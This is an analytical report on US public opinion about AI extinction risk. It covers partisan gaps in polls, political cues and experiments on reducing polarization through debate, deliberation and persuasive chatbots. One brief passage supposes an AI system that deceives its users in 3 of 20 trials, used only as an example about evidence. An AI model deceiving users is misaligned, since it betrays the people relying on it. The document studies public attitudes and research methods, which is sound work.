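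The report came out in summer 2026, but the survey took place from 7 to 16 October 2025, so its results can't rule out a division that appeared later. The survey question also covers every kind of risk to society, so a person worried about deepfakes or unemployment could call AI extremely risky without believing that it might kill anyone. Worrying about a technology is also different from wanting less of it. Even in this survey, the parties differed on policy, with 54.3 percent of Democrats and 44.6 percent of Republicans supporting federal funding for AI research.

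Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning, reached a similar conclusion in a study from the same month. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Political alignment and several other personal characteristics together explained only 8 percent of the variation in concern.

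Two YouGov surveys from the same week differ on whether opinions about AI divide along party lines. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a survey for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concludes from a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September that views of AI don't closely follow age or partisanship.

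Both descriptions could be accurate. Democrats and Republicans could agree that the risks are serious but differ in how often they choose the stronger answer, "very serious." CBS was describing a range of opinions about AI, and found that optimists and pessimists differed partly in whether they expected it to take jobs.

The table compares these results with others. It includes an August 2023 poll of registered voters, described in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), and a February 2026 survey in which YouGov asked 2,177 adults about the danger from "a technology" rather than from AI. A positive gap means the left was more worried.

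| When | Opinion | Democrats or left | Republicans or right | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 | YouGov |
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten humanity's existence | 75% | 78% | −3 | WIOD |
| October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 48.7% | 47% | +2 | Eom and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% | +9 | YouGov |
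| Spring 2026 | AI will have negative effects on society | 51% | 41% | +10 | YouGov |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | +17 | YouGov |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | +11 | The Blaze |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 | YouGov |

These rows don't make a proper trend, because almost every one uses a different question, and only YouGov's about the end of humanity is repeated. Still, the gaps from 2026 all run in the same direction, opposite to the slight gaps from 2023. A moderate partisan division over AI's dangers has probably opened, and it seems to have begun before the summer.

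### Different beliefs behind the same average

A study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* by Sophie Borwein and colleagues found political divisions of another kind. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect jobs, prices and product quality. Using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, they found four sets of beliefs about AI's economic effects.

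Borwein and colleagues found that one group of people expected AI to help workers do their jobs and give consumers cheaper, better products. Another group expected companies to replace workers to save money. This second group preferred policies that would delay or prevent job losses, such as restrictions on businesses, while the optimists preferred help with retraining. These beliefs were closely related to people's existing political preferences, and the researchers think politicians could exploit them.

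This doesn't contradict the Wisconsin survey. Suppose 48 percent of each party finds AI very risky, but most of the worried Democrats fear layoffs and most of the worried Republicans fear mass government surveillance. A politician who campaigns against corporate greed could win over the worried Democrats but not the worried Republicans, and the party averages would then diverge.

It is only a prediction that politicians could do this, and the study concerned economic beliefs rather than extinction. Someone can expect mass unemployment and still think it absurd that AI would kill everyone. But people in the CBS survey who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways. If a party campaigned against job losses from AI, its supporters might also become more receptive to warnings about extinction, though the CBS figures can't show that one worry causes the other.

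### Taking a lead from politicians

Few voters have time to study machine learning, so many will judge the issue partly by what politicians they trust say about it. Political scientists call such signals cues. If Zaller is right, well-informed voters are the most likely to notice these cues. Voters can also move away from the position of a party they oppose. For example, they may become more worried about a technology because a president they dislike is promoting it.

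Climate change is a precedent for an issue dividing along party lines. A Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and in the late 1990s Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to tell pollsters that global warming had begun. By then, party leaders were moving apart. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which required rich countries to limit their emissions, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. By 2008 a large majority of Democrats thought warming had begun, compared with fewer than half of Republicans. Most of that gap came from Democrats becoming more convinced, much as most of the gap over AI extinction has come from liberals becoming more worried.

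Damage to the ozone layer was also an invisible, global danger that scientists had discovered, but it never divided American voters the way climate change has. Ronald Reagan's administration supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals responsible, and the Senate approved it unanimously, so supporting the treaty didn't mark anyone as a Democrat. Manufacturers could also replace the chemicals fairly cheaply, whereas cutting carbon emissions affects how people travel, heat their homes and earn a living. Because cheap remedies make it easier for leaders to agree, this comparison can't show how much their agreement mattered by itself.

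Slowing AI development could be expensive, which makes the issue more like climate change. Leaders have also begun to take sides. Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

But the right isn't united behind Trump on this. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, headlined a Washington forum called "The Pro-Human Assembly" with Sanders that month, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. So a conservative who worries about AI can follow Bannon without feeling he has joined the other side. If this disagreement continues, AI could divide conservatives instead of uniting them against liberals.

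The steady 44 or 45 percent among conservatives could mean that cues have had little effect on them, or that the year's news raised their worry while Trump's position lowered it by about as much. The polls can't show which is true. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiment gives some reason to doubt that a single cue changes opinions much, though hearing the same cue every week for several years might have a larger effect.

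Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI yet, which should also weaken party cues. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle the issue. An April poll by Fox News (2026) had put Democrats ahead by 51 to 46 percent, within the margin of error. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do better.

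AI could also become partisan if people associate it with an older dispute. In another AP poll, cited by Common Dreams, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The Democratic share was up from about half in 2025. If voters come to see AI as an environmental issue, some may judge extinction warnings by their view of environmentalists, much as reactions to the Zika virus divided once Kahan and colleagues linked it to global warming.

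### When voters move first

Politicians also respond to voters, so a party gap doesn't prove that leaders created it. The clearest example concerns the data centres that house AI systems. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by survey researchers after the November 2026 elections, reports their August survey of 1,000 adults. Seventy-six percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centres in their own communities. Trump strongly supported building data centres, but many Republican candidates had distanced themselves from unrestricted construction by election day. Voters then approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres.

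Here a party leader's support failed to win over most of his own party's voters, and candidates adjusted. But voters can judge local noise, water use and electricity bills for themselves much more easily than the chance of extinction. In the same survey, 28 percent of people mentioned environmental harm and only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Voters may depend more on leaders for their opinions about extinction.

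The researchers think their result gives Democrats in the new Congress a reason to take up AI regulation. If they do, and Republicans oppose them, the party cues will become clearer than they were in September. Nobody seems to have published a poll on AI extinction taken since the election.

### Why the gap doesn't show that hearing both sides divides people

YouGov's figures show opinion dividing by party, or at least by ideology, but this isn't attitude polarization. Liberals and conservatives weren't on opposite sides in 2023, when almost the same share of each was concerned, and only liberals have moved since. The figures also don't show what respondents had heard.

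The gap could open even if hearing both sides polarizes nobody. Suppose that hearing a warning alone makes one in three unconcerned people concerned, whatever their politics, and that hearing a warning with a rebuttal changes nobody's mind. If, since 2023, every liberal had heard only warnings and every conservative had heard both sides, the share concerned would have risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and stayed at 45 percent among conservatives. These figures match YouGov's results to within a point, and in this example the whole difference comes from the two groups having heard different things.

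The presidency also passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump between the surveys. A liberal who trusted Biden's government in 2023 to deal with dangerous AI may have become more worried because Trump is now in charge, without hearing any new argument about the technology. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

Some of the change could come from people relabelling themselves. If worried moderates began calling themselves liberals and unworried liberals stopped, concern among liberals would rise even though nobody had changed their mind about AI. This could hardly explain all of the change, because 19 of every 100 liberals would have to be worried newcomers who had replaced unworried ones. Researchers can measure the effect of relabelling by questioning the same people repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), for instance,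 covers 1,320 adults interviewed in June and July, of whom 1,241 had also taken part in February or March.

Steady figures can be just as misleading. If worried conservatives had become terrified since 2023, and unworried ones had become certain that the danger was imaginary, their attitudes would have polarized, but the share who were concerned would still be about 44 percent. Researchers would detect this by surveying the same people repeatedly and recording each person's risk estimate. They still couldn't tell whether hearing both sides had caused it, because people choose which podcasts and debates to listen to.

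## Does the way the two sides are presented change the outcome?

The organisers of a debate on AI can change how people hear each case by asking listeners to check their own reasoning, letting them discuss the arguments with strangers, or having a chatbot make the opposing case. Researchers have tested all three, but apparently not on AI extinction. AI Impacts' poll came closest, since some participants saw unanswered objections, but it didn't randomly assign people to see them. The other evidence concerns attitudes to AI in general, AI regulation, and political issues such as immigration and postal voting.

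### Imagining the opposite result

In 1984, Lord and colleagues tested two instructions that a moderator could give an audience in under a minute. They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible when judging new evidence on a social issue. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. In a parallel experiment, they studied how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Across the two experiments, which included 150 people, considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did.

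The instruction to be fair probably fails because most people think they are already being fair. Someone who has found a real flaw in a study she disagrees with doesn't feel biased, and won't notice that she never looked for the same flaw in a study she liked. Telling her to consider the opposite gives her something specific to check.

Suppose researchers report that an AI system deceived its users in 3 of 20 trials, and a sceptic objects that 20 trials are too few. She should ask whether she would have made the same objection if the system had been honest in all 20. If not, the number of trials isn't her real reason for rejecting the result.

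However, three deceptions are enough to show that the system sometimes deceives people, while 20 honest trials can't show that it never does. A system that deceived its users 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 20 trials without a deception. The sceptic could therefore have a good reason to treat the two results differently, but only if she has thought of this difference.

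Prior beliefs can also justify rating two otherwise identical studies differently, so the instruction is more useful for finding flaws on both sides than for making people rate both sides equally.

Most arguments in an extinction debate aren't studies whose results can be reversed, but a listener can still check whether she holds them all to the same standard. In Toronto, Max Tegmark compared AI to humans wiping out other species, and Yann LeCun compared it to the turbojet. A listener who accepts the first comparison and dismisses the second as "just an analogy" should ask whether she would accept an equally loose comparison from the other side.

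The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reports that telling people to consider the opposite has reduced overconfidence, confirmation bias and hindsight bias, mostly in laboratory studies of students. It also cites good results with managers and police officers. These findings don't show that the instruction would bring an audience closer together, and there may be little attitude polarization for it to prevent. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* reports that in later experiments on mixed evidence, people's actual attitudes moved, if anything, slightly toward each other.

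### Six weeks of learning about AI

*Engagement modes and attitude polarization toward AI* (Duan, Ma’rof and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest experiment on how people learn about AI. The six-week experiment randomly assigned 132 undergraduates at a university in northern China to one of three formats. One group took an online course with expert lectures and a teaching assistant to answer questions. Another held discussions with trained moderators, assigned roles and time limits. The third chose articles, videos and case studies from a prepared list. Each group spent 12 to 18 hours on the subject.

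The researchers measured general attitudes to AI, such as how useful students think it is to society and how worrying they find its decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. They counted a student as more polarized the further their answer was from 3, the neutral point. The table shows the average change in that distance.

| Format | After six weeks | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Course | −0.15 | −0.12 |
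| Moderated discussion | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Own research | +0.22 | +0.19 |

Students' views on using AI for grading, campus shuttles and surveillance also became less extreme after the course and more extreme after independent research, and barely changed after discussion.

If each group had 44 students, the difference of 0.37 between the course and independent research has a standard error of about 0.08, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The change in the discussion group could easily be due to chance, although Duan and colleagues report a significant effect from their regression. The study had no group that carried on with normal life, so we can't tell how much attitudes would have changed anyway.

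A bigger problem is that the study measures distance from neutral, which isn't attitude polarization. A student who goes from 2 to 4 has changed sides but counts as unchanged. The independent research group would show the same rise of 0.22 if every student had started at 3 and ended at 3.22, in perfect agreement, or if half had gone up by that amount and half had gone down. To show whether students moved apart, the study would have to report separately how those who started out favourable and those who started out unfavourable changed.

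The reported numbers also have problems. The article gives the standard deviation of attitudes at the start as 0.86 in one place and 0.20 in another. If attitudes followed a bell curve, the first figure means students began about 0.69 points from neutral on average, so the course reduced that distance by roughly a fifth. With the second figure, they began only 0.16 points away, and the course would have left nearly everybody exactly neutral. The article also gives an average of 3.45 for how often students saw AI content on social media, on a scale with a maximum of 3. It reports that all five hypotheses were supported, including one that rests on a p-value of 0.19. These may be reporting mistakes that don't affect the main result, but they are a good reason to replicate the study.

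The proposed explanation doesn't fit the results well either. Duan and colleagues expected mental effort to make attitudes more extreme, because people struggling with difficult material fall back on shortcuts. Yet they describe the course as demanding, and it made attitudes less extreme. They suggest that students trusted the course's sources and so put less unproductive effort into working out what to believe. That could be true, but they didn't randomly assign students to levels of effort or trust, and the formats differed in many other ways.

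A simpler possibility is that students in the course all got the same material from a teacher, while those doing their own research could choose theirs. Taber and Lodge's more knowledgeable students, given a similar choice, mostly picked arguments from groups they agreed with. If choice is the cause, a debate should be more like the course, because everyone in the room hears both speakers, and a podcast should be more like independent research, because listeners can switch off halfway through.

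### Random samples and balanced briefings

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to estimate what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study and discuss it. Organisers survey a random sample and send everyone briefing papers that set out the arguments on each side. Participants then talk in small moderated groups, agree on questions for a panel of opposing experts, and answer the survey again. The method would suit AI extinction well because participants hear both sides and are recruited at random instead of volunteering for a talk on the subject, although they can still decline the invitation.

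Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberation in which 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law. The lab compared them with control groups, which neither the Harvard event nor the Munk Debates had. But the law mainly concerns algorithms that make decisions about people, and the lab points out that it doesn't cover generative AI, so participants could change their minds about it without thinking about extinction.

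The lab ran another poll with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It covered AI chatbots, including how human they should seem and what information they should draw on. These topics are also not closely related to extinction.

A sample of about 200 is also smaller than it looks when people deliberate in groups. One persuasive member can shift a whole table, so people at the same table aren't independent of each other. If groups have ten members and the correlation between their answers is 0.1, then 202 people provide about as much information as

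202 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 106

people who never met. That may be enough to measure an average shift, but it leaves a weak test of whether believers and sceptics shifted differently.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that people rearrange their opinions after deliberation in complicated ways that standard measures of polarization may not detect. As with the Munk vote, equal numbers could switch in each direction and leave the totals unchanged. The paper also finds that opinion change is related to which well-reasoned arguments people take up, but this is only a correlation. People may take up an argument because it is well reasoned, or call it well reasoned because it has just persuaded them.

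People may not need to meet to get the benefit. In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with one of six language models. Their views changed modestly and tended to move in the same direction as people's views had in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. Perhaps the arguments cause much of the change in both settings. But the comparison uses average shifts, which don't show whether either method widened the gap between camps.

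Few people will ever take part in a deliberative poll, so supporters of the method also hope to influence everyone else. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that the media could report the reasons participants gave for their final opinions, reasons that should carry some weight with the wider public if the sample was representative. Newspaper readers would then get the participants' conclusions without the briefings, the discussion or the chance to question an expert, so their experience would be closer to reading a short article than to deliberating.

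### Who makes the opposing case

Debates about AI extinction usually feature experts, and in at least one experiment, opposing views from experts increased polarization on the issue studied. *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021) describes this randomized survey experiment by Spitz and colleagues, in which opposing views from celebrities made no difference to people's willingness to change their opinions, whether or not they liked the celebrity.

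This is hard to reconcile with the student experiment, in which attitudes became less extreme among students who found their sources more reliable. People may feel more threatened by an expert who disagrees with them than by a celebrity who does, whereas a course presents expertise as something to learn from. Or one of the findings may be wrong. Spitz and colleagues also studied people who heard an opposing view, while the audience at a debate like the one in Toronto hears well-qualified experts on both sides, so a worried listener who feels challenged by LeCun can take comfort from Yoshua Bengio.

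People may be more receptive to messages against their views when the messages come from AI rather than a person. This was the result in four preregistered studies with 2,061 participants in total, who also saw AI as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them. The studies found only preliminary evidence that this receptiveness led to a greater change in attitudes or less hostility to the other side, so it may not lead to agreement.

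AI extinction could be the one subject where this advantage disappears. Someone who fears that AI systems will deceive people has little reason to trust a chatbot that says they won't, since a dangerous system might say the same. A sceptic might suspect that a chatbot's warnings are marketing for its makers. Listeners could still judge the chatbot's arguments on their merits, but they may be unwilling to.

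### Arguing with a chatbot

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 469 Americans argued with a chatbot about subjects such as postal voting and oil drilling. The researchers randomly assigned them to argue for or against their own view, in either an adversarial debate or a collaborative discussion. Another 58 people wrote an essay for or against their own view instead.

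Zhu and colleagues found that people who defended their own view moved further toward the other side than people who argued against it, by a fifth of a standard deviation. They had expected the opposite, in line with earlier classroom studies suggesting that playing devil's advocate reduces polarization. Among people defending their own view, those who faced the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further than those who wrote an essay. The essay groups were tiny, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.8.

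A likely reason is that the chatbot always argued against whatever position the person took. People who defended their own view heard a fluent case against it, while people who played devil's advocate had to come up with the opposing arguments themselves and heard good arguments for what they already believed. Both groups dealt with both sides, but the chatbot probably made the better arguments.

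Zhu and colleagues also predicted that an adversarial debate would backfire on people defending their own view, because they would focus on fending off attacks. They found no significant difference between debate and collaborative discussion in that group. This suggests that firm disagreement needn't harden opinion, although firm disagreement is different from the insults in Velez and Liu's hostile paragraphs. Among people playing devil's advocate, discussion did more than debate to narrow the gap between their feelings toward people who agreed with them and toward people who didn't.

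Playing devil's advocate may have benefits that take longer to appear. Over the two weeks after the first session, people who had argued against their own view with the chatbot became slightly better, by their own account, at seeing other people's perspectives. Zhu and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis and had only ten essay writers for comparison, so the result is best treated as an idea to test in a future experiment.

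### Why a personal opponent brings people together

In these conversations, unlike in a debate, people on opposite sides hear different arguments. Suppose a believer puts the risk of AI extinction at 30 percent and a sceptic puts it at 10 percent, and a good argument moves either of them 4 points toward the side it supports. If they attend the same balanced debate, the arguments cancel out and the gap stays at 20 points. If each defends their view against a chatbot, the believer hears only rebuttals and drops to 26 percent, while the sceptic hears only warnings and rises to 14 percent. The gap shrinks to 12 points even though neither has become more open-minded.

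If people with opposing views move in the same direction when they hear the same argument, organisers can bring two camps together by giving each the other's arguments, or drive them apart by giving each its own. The chatbot studies are therefore better evidence of the effect of choosing arguments for each listener than of the effect of two-sided exposure.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter 2025) reports a December 2024 experiment in which 811 Americans could talk with a chatbot for six minutes about American support for Ukraine. One version was instructed to persuade people to choose the middle of a seven-point scale, using different arguments for conservatives and liberals. This version reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and an effect was still detectable a month later in a survey designed to look unrelated.

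The control chatbot was instructed to make people feel validated and leave them more confident in their existing opinion. Some of the 20 points may therefore come from that chatbot keeping people's views the same or making them more extreme, whereas a conversation about holidays might have let those views drift back toward the middle.

In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with a page of text containing the same arguments and with human persuaders, who could earn a dollar for changing their partner's mind. All three reduced polarization by roughly 10 points, with no significant difference between them. People enjoyed talking to the chatbot more, but enjoyment didn't predict whether they changed their minds. Those who said they had learned something new were more likely to have changed their minds, especially if they trusted the source.

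If a page of text really works as well as a conversation, the format may matter less than the arguments. But the 10 points come from comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones, and the experiment had no untreated group. It also left out everyone who first chose the middle of the scale, so people who answered on a whim could move into the middle the second time but not out of it. Regression to the mean would therefore have produced some apparent moderation under all three formats, which could make them look more alike than they are.

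Applying this method to AI extinction would require deciding where the middle is. Walter could treat keeping support for Ukraine at its current level as the moderate position because it was a real policy between two alternatives. For a believer at 50 percent and a sceptic at 1 percent, the midpoint is 25.5 percent if you average the percentages but about 9 percent if you average the log-odds. Neither number is more likely to be right just because it lies between their estimates, and a chatbot instructed to bring both people to 9 percent would be arguing for a position neither had proposed.
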